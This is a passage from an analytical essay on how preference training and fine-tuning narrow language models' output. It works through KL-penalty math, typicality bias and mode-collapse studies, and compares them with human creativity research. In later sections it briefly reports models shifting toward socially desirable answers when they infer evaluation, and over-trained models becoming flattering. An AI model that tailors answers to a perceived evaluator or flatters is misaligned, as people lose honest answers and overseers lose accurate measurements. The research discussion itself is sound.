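When Dierking and colleagues asked which of two answers expressed the opposing value, the models usually got it wrong on the same questions, so mostly they were not refusing to cooperate. After the researchers gave the Llama-3.1 models a little training on this recognition task alone, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models largely kept their trained preference. The two tasks use similar wording, so the models may partly have learned how to handle that kind of question. Some models that no longer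 picked the opposing answer could still argue for that side in their own words, but further training weakened this ability too.

Real post-training is less extreme than this experiment, because its examples don't all favor the same side of one disagreement. The experiment also concerned values, and a model that can't argue for collectivism may still be able to write an unusual poem. But it is useful evidence about what causes the loss of variety, because it used the same one-sided lesson with each training method, and models learned that lesson as well from imitation as from preferences.

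### The same metaphors from different companies

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that models from different companies often repeat the same things. If each company's raters had their own tastes, preference training should instead make each company's model repetitive in its own way. The researchers studied more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests, taken from real chatbot conversations, 50 times each.

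When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe a line of iPhone cases, and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

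These similarity scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to the same request would normally be. Jiang and colleagues mention that random pairs of answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but these pairs mostly answer different requests, and the researchers warn that they are not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead used pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. Two models with an average similarity of 0.71 may therefore have expressed quite different ideas.

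Some of the effect remains in this test, since the answers in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 more recent models, and 80.5% of them mentioned a river. Among the answers that offered one metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was only 1.86. But most of the 11 other topics they tried produced more variety than time did. Neither team collected metaphors from people, who may also think of rivers.

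Jiang and colleagues don't settle why models from different companies give similar answers. They suggest that companies may share sources of training data, or that models may learn from text that other models wrote. Olmo 3, for example, learned from the answers of models by OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Preference training could also produce the similarity if raters at different companies share a taste for familiar answers. Another finding gives this explanation some support. When Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer, reward models predicted the ratings less well for answers on which people disagreed. A reward model that misses such differences would push a language model toward a single taste, but similarity between finished models can't show that this happened.

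### Rewording the second premise

Post-training often makes a language model's answers to the same request less varied, and preference training is one of the stages that can cause this. How much it contributes depends on the task, the data and how much variety the earlier stages have left. The claim that preference training narrows output should be qualified accordingly. It also needs a definition of the variety being counted, because part of the lost variety consists of mistakes, and some trained models still vary more than people do.

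In Olmo 3's stories, most of the loss of variety came while the model was learning to imitate examples, before it was trained on comparisons between answers. This makes the comparison with expected evaluation harder to defend. Judgment had already shaped such examples, since OpenAI chose highly rated samples for text-davinci-002 and Olmo 3 learned partly from models that had undergone RLHF. But a model trained this way is more like a student who learned to write by copying poems that judges liked than one who expects to be judged.

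## How preference training concentrates a model's output

Preference training removed less variety from Olmo 3's stories than imitation did, but it is the stage that most resembles being judged. Its goal is also precise enough that we can calculate which output probabilities would meet it perfectly. The calculation shows that a model can become repetitive even if its raters don't prefer familiar work.

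### Why reward alone favors one answer

Suppose a model tells joke y with probability p(y), and the reward model gives that joke a score r(y). Over many requests, the average reward is

Σ p(y) r(y)

If one joke has the highest score, the model's average score is highest when it tells only that joke, because any probability on another joke lowers the average. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would be a problem even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly. If one coffee joke really was the best, we still wouldn't want a model to tell only that joke. They grant, though, that a user who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the best answer.

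Ties in reward cause a different problem. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, considers a judge that gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one. A model that always repeats one right answer gets the same average reward as a model that gives all the right answers in turn, so training on average reward alone does not favor keeping the variety.

### The KL penalty and the best solution

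Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model tells joke y with probability b(y), the KL divergence is

KL(p‖b) = Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / b(y)]

This is zero when the two models have the same probabilities and positive otherwise. If a model starts with two jokes at 50% each, moving to 90% and 10% gives a divergence of 0.37, and telling only one joke gives 0.69. RLHF looks for the probabilities that maximize

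J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β KL(p‖b)

where β is the weight of the penalty. With a β of 0.1, dropping one of the two jokes costs 0.069 points of reward, so it is worthwhile only if the other joke raises the average by more than that.

The best solution multiplies each starting probability by an exponential of the reward:

p*(y) = b(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of b(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why no other solution is better, take the logarithm of this formula and solve for the reward:

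r(y) = β ln[p*(y) / b(y)] + β ln Z

Then put this expression for r(y) into J(p). The terms with b(y) cancel, which leaves

J(p) = β ln Z − β KL(p‖p*)

The first term does not depend on the model. The second subtracts a divergence that is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the unique optimum. DPO is designed to reach the same solution.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well it fits the evidence. Here the starting model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. On this reading, output can lose variety because the target p* is itself narrow or because training fails to reach a varied target.

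Developers choose widely different values of β. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a chosen value. The lecture also shows a run that trained an earlier Olmo model on checkable tasks with β set to zero.

### Small differences in score

Dividing the solution for one answer by the solution for another removes Z:

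p*(1) / p*(2) = [b(1) / b(2)] × e^((r(1) − r(2))/β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this ratio to show that the target is often narrow by design. Suppose two jokes start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher. The odds in its favor depend on β:

| β | Odds in favor of the higher-scoring joke |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
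| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.001 | more than 10⁴³ to 1 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β, but the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying both β and the rewards by ten leaves the solution unchanged.

In the usual version of RLHF, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other, so the solution raises those odds to the power 1/β. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the first of two jokes that start out equally likely. With a β of 1, the trained model tells that joke 60% of the time, matching the raters' preferences. With a β of 0.1, it tells that joke 98% of the time and the other, which 40% of raters preferred, only 2% of the time. Such splits are normal. Korbak and colleagues cite two RLHF projects in which raters agreed with one another only 68% and 72%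 of the time.

The score differences can come from the reward model's errors rather than anybody's taste, since the model will rarely give two equally good jokes exactly the same score. If three equally likely jokes score 0.52, 0.50 and 0.47, a β of 0.01 changes their probabilities to about 88%, 12% and 0.6%.

The KL penalty keeps the probability of every answer above zero, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, which seems to contradict this analysis. But the proof allows an answer to have a probability of one in 10⁴³, and no user will ever see such an answer.

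When the penalty is weak, training can also concentrate a model's output on an unusual answer instead of a conventional one. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, the starting model gives a common answer about seven times as often as a rare one, but the rare answer earns a reward of 1 and the common one 0.75. After training, the common answer is still more likely if β is above about 0.13, but the rare answer is more likely if β is lower.

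Real training also falls well short of the extreme odds in the table. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on real chatbot requests, using a reward model as the judge and two standard reinforcement learning methods. The average reward rose from 10.9 to about 15, so training had clearly changed the model. The average number of distinct kinds of answer fell only from 4.01 to 3.96 with one method and 3.88 with the other, and both drops are within the margin of error. A measure of variety in meaning fell by about 12%, while the wording became more varied. The formula describes the end point of perfect training, and developers stop long before reaching it.

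### Equal scores and familiar jokes

When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential term in the ratio equals one, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the starting model. If the starting model tells one joke 15 times as often as another that earns the same reward, the perfectly trained model does too, whatever the value of β. The starting model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, and preference training of this kind doesn't restore any variety lost at that stage.

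Dymetman applies this to a judge who only marks answers right or wrong. Suppose a model gives three right answers 10%, 22% and 18% of the time and two wrong answers 25% each. As β approaches zero, the solution approaches 20%, 44% and 36% for the right answers and zero for the wrong ones, so the model loses only the variety in its mistakes.

Judges of creative work are unlikely to be so neutral. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters break ties in favor of text that feels typical, and they give several psychological reasons. People tend to like things more when they have encountered them before, an effect that Zajonc described in 1968 and that is separate from the theory of arousal discussed above. People also tend to judge easy-to-read text as truer and better, and to accept information more readily when it fits what they already believe.

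To model this typicality bias, Zhang and colleagues use the base model's probability as a measure of how typical a text is. They write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln b(y)

where r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, but it is the same for all answers to a request and cancels out.) The starting model here is the base model. Putting this reward into the solution gives

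p*(y) ∝ b(y) × e^(r_true(y)/β) × e^((α/β) ln b(y))

The sign ∝ means that we still have to rescale the results to add up to one. Because e^(c ln b) is the same as b^c, the last factor is b(y) raised to the power α/β, and we can combine it with the first:

p*(y) ∝ b(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(r_true(y)/β)

Among equally good answers, the second factor is the same for all and cancels, so training raises each starting probability to a power greater than one, which sharpens the distribution.

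Suppose the base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the raters have an α of 0.2. With a β of 0.1, the exponent is 1 + 0.2/0.1 = 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.16, and dividing by that sum gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Other values of β give:

| β | Exponent | First joke | Second joke | Third joke | Effective number of jokes |
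|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1.4 |

The model can still tell the third joke as often as the first, but only if the third joke's real quality is higher by (α + β) × ln(0.5/0.2), which is 0.27 when β is 0.1. Without typicality bias, an advantage of 0.09 would be enough. Lowering β, the penalty for departing from the starting distribution, reduces the required advantage, but never below 0.18, because the raters' bias remains.

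### Testing for typicality bias

To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. They paired answers to the same request that had equal correctness ratings, which gave 6,874 pairs. The answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a margin of error of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

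Suppose the tokens in one answer are, on average, 2.7 times as probable as those in another. Under Zhang and colleagues' model, with an α of 0.57, a rater would prefer the first answer about 64% of the time. This bias is noticeable but leaves plenty of room for other preferences.

The test controls for correctness but not for other parts of quality, such as clarity, completeness or tone. A base model may give a higher probability to the clearer of two correct answers because much of the text it learned from was clear, so some of the measured typicality bias could be people's reasonable preference for good writing. The dataset also suits requests with correct answers, and we can't assume that people rate jokes or poems in the same way.

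It is also hard to calculate the amount of sharpening from the measured α. The formula uses the probability of a whole answer, whereas the test used the average log probability per piece of text. For a joke of 20 pieces, an α of 0.57 for the average is equivalent to only about 0.03 for the whole joke. With a β of 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.3, whereas putting 0.57 straight into the formula would give 6.7. The three jokes' probabilities would change only slightly, to about 0.55, 0.28 and 0.17. A smaller β would increase the sharpening, and a longer text would reduce it at the same β. The test is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

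### When training misses its target

In practice, training often changes the proportions of equally rewarded answers, although the solution preserves them. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model to produce 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. They tried several penalty strengths and repeated the training from different random starting points. In all but one of the runs with the standard method, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favored.

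Dymetman's explanation is that a real model can't produce every possible set of probabilities, so training has to settle for a compromise. In the example with three right answers, one compromise is right 93% of the time and keeps the right answers close to their ideal proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. When β is below about 0.06, the repetitive model scores better on the objective because its five extra percentage points of accuracy outweigh its larger penalty. Weakening the penalty brings the ideal solution closer to the varied one but can push a real model toward repetition.

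Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look instead at how probabilities change during training. The training procedure can only reward answers that the model actually gives, and it gives common answers more often. A common good joke therefore gets more upward adjustments than an equally good rare one, which makes it more common still. In a simplified model with no KL penalty, the odds between two answers change at the rate

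d/dt ln(p₁/p₂) = p₁A₁ − p₂A₂

where the advantage A is an answer's reward minus the current average reward.

Suppose a model tells one good joke 30% of the time and another 20% of the time, and botches the joke the other 50% of the time. Good jokes earn a reward of 1 and botched ones 0, so the average reward is 0.5 and both good jokes have an advantage of 0.5. The upward push is 0.15 for the first joke and 0.10 for the second. If we follow the equations until botched jokes make up about 1% of answers, the model tells the first joke 80% of the time and the second 19%. Only removing the botched jokes would have left the two good jokes at 60% and 40%.

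Sinha and colleagues go too far when they conclude that maximizing average reward makes collapse inevitable, even among equally good answers. If every answer earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero, and the formula would predict no change. The feedback depends on some answers being worse than others, so in the joke example it slows down as the botched jokes disappear. A KL penalty also changes the objective, so that the best solution keeps equally good answers in their original proportions. Sinha and colleagues accept that the penalty opposes the collapse, but argue that developers have to tune it carefully. The runs that ended with only one number suggest that a weak penalty often isn't enough.

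They also tested the idea on a grid with two goals that earned the same reward. A program could reach one goal by 35 routes and the other by 7. They trained it with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each attempt against others in the same group, and added a bonus for randomness. The program found both goals early in training, but by the end it went to the goal with 35 routes almost every time. A joke that a model can word in many ways may have a similar advantage over one that works in only a few wordings.

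Sinha and colleagues tested language models on puzzles with many valid answers. After GRPO training with a KL penalty, the models found 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid answers on three kinds of puzzle. When the researchers divided each reward by how often its answer had appeared in the group, the figures rose to 44%, 90% and 61%. This correction removes the advantage of common answers but also gives rare ones extra reward, so the improvement doesn't prove that the feedback caused the original losses. The Olmo 3 models that went straight to reinforcement learning kept most of their variety, so severe collapse is not a general rule.

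### Copying a few teachers

A model that imitates its examples perfectly reproduces their proportions, so repetitive examples make it repetitive. Suppose the base model again tells three jokes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and developers fine-tune it on equal numbers of jokes from two teacher models. One teacher tells the first joke 90% of the time and the second 10%, while the other tells them 70% and 30% of the time. The student learns to tell the first joke 80% of the time and the second 20%, and it loses the third because neither teacher told it. The effective number of jokes drops from 2.8 to 1.6 even though no one compared two jokes, and adding more teachers would help only if they told different jokes.

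This loss can add to the effect of typicality bias. If the teachers have already been through preference training, the student may start at 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. If the student then goes through preference training too, with the same α and β and raters who find the same jokes familiar, the probabilities become about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. A researcher who measured only the second round would find a modest loss and might conclude that preferences matter little, although they had caused the whole decline.

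### Which causes need a conservative judge

Only one of these causes depends on raters who prefer the familiar:

| Cause | Needs a conservative judge? | Which answers survive |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality bias | Yes | Those the base model already found likely |
| Small score gaps becoming large probability gaps | No | Those with the highest scores, even by a tiny margin |
| Common answers receiving more updates | No | The most common of the good answers |
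| Imitating a few teachers | No, and it needs no judge during training | Those the teachers gave |

If the raters slightly preferred unusual jokes, α in the typicality formula would be negative. With an α of −0.05 and a β of 0.1, the exponent would be 0.5, and the probabilities of the three jokes would change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, making the model's output more varied. But if the raters all scored the same unusual joke 0.1 higher than the other two, a β of 0.01 would make the model tell that joke more than 99.9% of the time, so its output would be less conventional but even more repetitive.

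So a repetitive model isn't proof of conservative raters. Knowing which joke the model repeats doesn't settle the question either, because typicality bias and the feedback during training both favor jokes that were already common. A better test would be to train two copies of the same starting model, one on the original reward and one on the reward with the estimated typicality bias subtracted. Any extra repetition in the first copy would be evidence of the raters' taste for the familiar, while repetition in both would need another explanation.

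## The argument that the mechanism is the same

The mathematics of preference training covers answers, scores and probabilities, but has no term for a writer's expectation of being judged. Anyone who argues that models' output narrows in the same way as people's therefore needs a more abstract similarity, perhaps in the role that training plays or in the mathematical form of the change.

### Preference training as outside pressure

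*The Missing Drive*, which appeared in 2026, makes the case from roles. Many researchers have studied what models know and how well they think divergently, which correspond to two of the components in Amabile's theory. The third component, intrinsic motivation, has received less attention because machines seem to lack the consciousness it requires. The paper looks for a functional counterpart instead, and we can lay out its argument about RLHF in four steps:

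1. In people, intrinsic motivation helps creativity and extrinsic pressure suppresses it.
2. A mechanism in a language model can play the same role as motivation does in people, even if the model experiences nothing.
3. RLHF plays the role of extrinsic pressure.
4. RLHF should therefore suppress a model's creativity.

The third step has some appeal. In both cases, the standard is the approval of someone other than the writer. Telling a student that judges will read their work leaves the student's skills intact, and similarly, a short round of preference training need not erase what a model learned from billions of pages. In *When Rewards Kill Creativity*, the creativity researcher Keith Sawyer summarizes Amabile's view that thinking about judgment while working can shift attention in a way that narrows thinking. A defender of the argument could say that preference training makes such a shift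 permanent.

The paper divides motivation into five dimensions and pairs each with something developers can do:

| Dimension | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|
| Creative intent | Giving the model a persona or instructions |
| Persistence | Structured creativity methods |
| Social motivation | Discussion among several models |
| Intrinsic reward | Training objectives that favor creativity |
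| Freedom from extrinsic constraint | Less of the pressure attributed to RLHF |

The abstract of *The Missing Drive* reports experimental evidence for three dimensions but doesn't name them. It introduces the claim about RLHF with "we argue", so that claim looks untested. The first three dimensions are the most likely to have been tested, since they require only different prompts or several models talking to one another. Even if prompting with a persona succeeded, we would learn little about RLHF. To test the RLHF claim, researchers would have to compare a model before and after preference training, and then show that any loss of creativity came from something like pressure. Small score differences and uneven updates don't resemble pressure, but they can also reduce variety.

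### A formal case from arousal

The case from mathematical form is a reconstruction, which combines Zajonc's theory with the RLHF formula and which neither Zajonc nor Zhang and colleagues proposed. In Zajonc's theory, arousal multiplies the strength of every response tendency, which favors the dominant response. He gave no rule for turning strengths into probabilities, so we have to add one. A common choice is

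P(i) = e^(D × Hᵢ) / Σ e^(D × Hⱼ)

where Hᵢ is the habit strength of response i and D is the person's drive. Let pᵢ be the probability of response i when D equals 1. Since e^(D × H) is the same as e^H raised to the power D, any other level of drive gives

P(i) ∝ pᵢ^D

This is sharpening, with drive as the exponent, so tripling a person's drive would turn probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Among equally good answers, typicality bias also raises each probability to a power, 1 + α/β. When α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, that power is 3, which is why the three jokes had the same numbers.

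The likeness extends to when the change helps. Zajonc argued that an audience improves performance if the dominant response is correct and harms it otherwise. If the first of the three responses is the correct one, tripling the drive raises accuracy from 50% to 78%. If the third is correct, accuracy falls from 20% to 5%. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies the same question for language models that solve math and programming problems. It defines a gap δ, which is the average log probability of a model's correct answers minus that of its incorrect ones. If k is the sharpening exponent and P is the share of correct answers, it follows that

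dP/dk = P(1 − P)δ

So more sharpening improves accuracy as long as correct answers are, on average, more probable than incorrect ones.

The rule fits some human data. In the experiment by Cottrell and colleagues with nonsense words, students who were alone gave about 10 of every 30 guesses to the two most practiced words and about 4 to the two least practiced. If we square each word's share and rescale, these figures become about 15 and 2. Students with spectators gave about 14 and 2, so an attentive audience had roughly the same effect as an exponent of two. Other rules that favor common responses might fit as well, since the figures come from straight lines fitted to pooled data.

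### The same form without a judge

A user can produce the same change, without any ratings or further training, by lowering the sampling temperature, a setting that most language models have. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. A temperature of one third has the same effect on the three probabilities as tripling the drive.

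Training can also produce the same sharpened distribution without any reward. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes an objective in which every answer earns a reward of zero and the KL penalty pulls the model toward a sharpened copy of the base model, so the best solution is that copy. Sharpening means that common answers have become more likely relative to rare ones. We can't tell from this change alone whether anxiety, raters or a user's setting caused it.

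The match also depends on the rule we added for choosing among responses. If people choose responses in proportion to their strengths, the probability of response i is D × Hᵢ divided by the sum of all D × Hⱼ. Drive (D) then cancels out, so arousal doesn't change the probabilities. Hull and Spence's theory alone doesn't determine which rule is right, so part of the match comes from the rule we chose when reconstructing the theory.

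Even with the convenient rule, the similarity covers only part of preference training. In Zajonc's theory, the drive produced by arousal multiplies every habit by the same amount, so a person's most likely response stays the most likely. Preference training can change the order of responses, so a rare joke can become the model's usual one if raters like it enough.

A shared formula would be better evidence of a shared cause if the same things changed both exponents. In people, the exponent should rise with an expert audience and fall as people calm down. In models, it depends on how much raters favor typical text and how heavily developers penalize changes to the model. Nobody has found a single manipulation that changes both exponents, and it is hard to imagine one.

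### Whether a model has any interest to displace

In Amabile's theory, outside pressure harms creativity by displacing interest in the task itself, or intrinsic motivation. The literal version of the argument therefore requires a language model to be interested in writing. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* argues that even agents, which are language models inside programs that let them plan, use tools and react to the results, lack intrinsic motivation. The paper accepts that agents can produce answers, evaluate them and try again, much as Amabile describes the creative process, but says they act only on external inputs. It also says they lack lasting learning from experience and intentions of their own.

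The point about external inputs is weaker than it looks, because an outside request doesn't rule out interest. Amabile's students didn't choose to write about joy and were fulfilling a course requirement, but they could still enjoy the task. The paper's better argument is that intrinsically motivated action must be voluntary and the person must experience it as their own. If this requires consciousness, as the paper holds, then a system without consciousness has no interest for RLHF to displace.

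*On the Creativity of AI Agents* calls the novelty bonus used in reinforcement learning only an approximate, synthetic version of intrinsic motivation. The field's labels can also be misleading. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classes a reward for correct answers as extrinsic and a reward for proper formatting as intrinsic, although developers impose both.

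The functional version doesn't require experience, and there is some behavioral evidence for it. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to rate how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings were stable when repeated (r = 0.88). In a separate session, models choosing between two tasks tended to pick the one they had rated higher. They also tended to perform better on tasks they rated higher, as judged by another language model (r = 0.33 to 0.41). One model explained its high rating for planning a vacation by calling the task fun and creative.

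A simpler explanation for these correlations is that a model's rating of a task may be a forecast of how well the model will perform. Christopher Ackerman suggests this in a discussion of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about research with Yujun Zhou. The models could also be repeating what people say about such tasks, since their ratings correlated at 0.47 with people's guesses about how motivated a typical person would be to do them.

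All five models that Nahum and colleagues tested had already been through post-training. If preference training had displaced the models' motivation, we would expect higher ratings before that training, but the study did not include base models. Nahum and colleagues leave the question of which training stage produced the patterns to future research. Their experiment with incentives doesn't show displacement either. Promises of money and threats of punishment raised the models' reported motivation, as did appeals to purpose, but the effects on performance varied from model to model. The performance score averaged creativity with six other qualities, so we can't tell from it whether a promised $1,000 made answers less creative.

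Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether outcomes that models appear to want affect their work. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals, and used these choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The models then entered a writing competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if a model's entry won. The tasks were essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations. Three language models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

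Entries written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons with entries written for a low-ranked one, which is no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Yet telling the models to do their best improved the writing in 25 of the 28, so the tasks left room for improvement and the judges could detect it.

This is evidence against treating a model's stated preferences as motives, though it concerns incentives and not interest in writing. It is also a problem for the functional argument. If RLHF acts as extrinsic pressure, a defender needs to explain why an outcome the model consistently prefers has no effect on its writing when a plain instruction does. A defender could answer that the pressure acts only through training, not through promises in a prompt, but Amabile used promises and expectations to apply pressure to people.

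### Prediction is an imposed goal too

A defender can reply that the base model's wide range of answers plays the role of interest, which leads people to explore. But if "intrinsic motivation" in a model just means varied output, the claim that RLHF reduces it adds nothing to the finding that RLHF reduces variety. The argument needs a cause of the variety that researchers can measure separately.

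The base model's variety also comes from an imposed goal. Developers choose the text, and training penalizes the model when it gives too little probability to the next piece. This goal is no more the model's own than the goal of pleasing raters, and base training is far longer. If outside control by itself narrowed output, base models should produce the narrowest output.

The loss of variety depends on the kind of goal. A model that predicts text well has to give rare continuations a probability that matches how often people write them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests that mode collapse comes partly from switching from matching a distribution to seeking high scores. This explains the loss of variety without any distinction between inside and outside. It also fits the fact that imitation can narrow a model's output when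 its examples are repetitive.

Researchers who do draw the distinction disagree about where RLHF belongs. *Value Internalization* (2024) compares human raters to caregivers, whose approval a child gradually turns into its own wants. By that comparison, a trained model is more like an adult with settled values than a student under pressure. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* also classes RLHF as internalized, but it counts training that works directly from outside preferences as extrinsic. DPO would then seem to be extrinsic. Yet DPO aims at the same solution as RLHF, so we can't use the label to predict how varied that solution is.

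### Expecting a judge and absorbing a judge's taste

Amabile's students knew about the judges while they wrote, but they could not learn what those particular poets liked. If ten other poets had done the rating, the scores might have changed, but the poems would have been the same. In preference training, by contrast, the raters' choices change the model, so if developers replaced the raters with people who love strange jokes, the model would tell different jokes. The procedure does not require the model to have any information that the raters exist.

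The most serious difference between the two cases is that preference training may work without the model expecting evaluation, whereas expectation is what Amabile manipulated in people. The post *Demand Characteristics* cites the AI researcher Alex Turner's argument that reward shapes a model from the outside, so the model doesn't have to represent or pursue reward.

The first of two replies is that a capable model may work out during training that someone is grading it. *Demand Characteristics* compares this to a participant in a psychology experiment who guesses what the researchers are studying. A model that did this and wrote for the grader it had in mind would be more like a student who expects judges. But the narrowing in the RLHF formula occurs without any such guess, so the guess would be a second cause.

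The second reply is that past judgments shape people too. A student whose essays have been graded for 12 years may write safely even when nobody will read the result. This is a better comparison with preference training, but accepting it means abandoning the claim about expected evaluation. Amabile randomly assigned students with similar histories to different conditions, so past grading can't account for the difference between her groups.

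### Telling a model that someone will judge it

An experimenter can copy Amabile's manipulation more directly by mentioning judges in a prompt. If models and people share a mechanism, this should make the model's answers more conventional and less varied.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, tried something close to this with 100 debates on whether artificial intelligence is conscious. Four copies of GPT-5.2 debated for ten rounds each time. In some debates, the prompt announced that university researchers were observing and evaluating the responses. In others, it described a closed session that nobody was monitoring. The researchers measured vocabulary by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words, and recorded how much this ratio changed from the first round to the last:

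| What the prompt said | Average change in vocabulary ratio |
|---|---|
| University researchers are evaluating | +24.9% |
| Unspecified observers are evaluating | +24.2% |
| An automated AI system is evaluating | +22.2% |
| Nobody is monitoring | +20.6% |
| Researchers are the audience but are not evaluating | +17.7% |

Mentioning evaluation did not narrow the vocabulary, which was slightly broader on average. The only reliable difference was between evaluation by university researchers and an audience that did not evaluate. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo call the broader vocabulary consistent with evaluation apprehension, but in Cottrell's theory apprehension strengthens dominant responses, which should make word choice more conventional. A repeat of four conditions gave averages within half a point of the first run. That is much closer than we would expect given the spread between debates, so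 the repeat adds little confidence.

The study also measured variety in wording, which is the wrong kind for our purpose because a debate can use many different words and still make the same arguments as every other debate. The researchers did find that the debates covered the same philosophical positions in all conditions, while the style changed, with more numbered lists and bold headings under observation.

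A prompt about judges can also improve a model's writing. In *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Zhou and Ackerman tried to write the most encouraging prompt they could. It told models that expert reviewers would judge the work and that their professional reputation depended on it. The prompt didn't raise scores on standard tests of science, math and programming, but it did improve several kinds of writing. This looks like the reverse of what happened to the "Joy" poems. But the prompt also called the model world-class and asked for its best effort, and the researchers kept the writing tasks because the prompt affected scores on them. They also scored overall quality, so the writing may have become better without becoming more original.

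Other evidence suggests that models adjust to what an evaluator would approve of. *The Generative AI Hawthorne Effect* reports that models gave more socially desirable answers when they could infer an evaluation, such as reporting fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression when they saw a whole questionnaire. This most resembles guessing the judge's taste, one of the explanations psychologists offer for people. A model could do this without arousal or loss of interest, by drawing on the many texts in which people present themselves well under evaluation.

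None of these experiments measured whether mentioning judges to a model changes how much its stories or poems differ from one another. This would be easy to test with a base model and its preference-trained version. If preference training had taught the model a general response to being judged, mentioning judges should reduce the variety of the trained model's stories more than the base model's.

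### Lower ratings in people and higher ratings in models

Work by Amabile's students received lower ratings when they expected it to be judged, whereas preference training is meant to raise ratings and generally does. Olmo 3's stories also improved, though mostly before preference training. It is odd that raters like the results of RLHF better if it affects models the way the pressure affected the students.

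The obvious reply is that training could make answers more appropriate but less novel, which might raise their quality and lower their creativity. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a test that scores the novelty of a model's words, given that they suit a context. Smaller model families often showed the most creativity, and advanced families favored appropriateness over novelty. The paper hypothesizes that training and alignment may be responsible, but advanced models differ from small ones in size and data as well as in preference training.

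The reply also weakens the comparison with people. The women who expected evaluation in Amabile's mirror experiment made less creative collages that were no better technically. A model that becomes less original but more polished has changed in a different way. A fair comparison would require experts to rate the creativity of single stories from the same model before and after preference training.

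Excessive preference training is a closer match. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the reward model's score can keep rising after the real quality of the answers has begun to fall. Too much of this training may also make models wordy, flattering or rigid. The language model ends up fitting the mistakes of the reward model, which is only a stand-in for human judges.

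If the students who wrote about joy misjudged what the poets valued, they may also have fitted their poems to the wrong standard. This is the strongest functional similarity between the two cases, because in both the work suits a substitute for the judge better than it suits the judge. But the similarity depends on a guess about the students. Also, a student could correct a mistaken idea of the judges by talking to them, while a developer would have to collect new comparisons or stop training earlier.

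### Reward and repeated habits

Some experiments on people resemble preference training more closely than Amabile's do. In 1982 the psychologist Barry Schwartz published *Reinforcement-Induced Behavioral Stereotypy*, in which college students pressed two buttons to move a light across a grid. They earned a reward when the light reached the opposite corner, which took exactly four presses of each button. The order didn't matter, so 70 different sequences earned the same reward.

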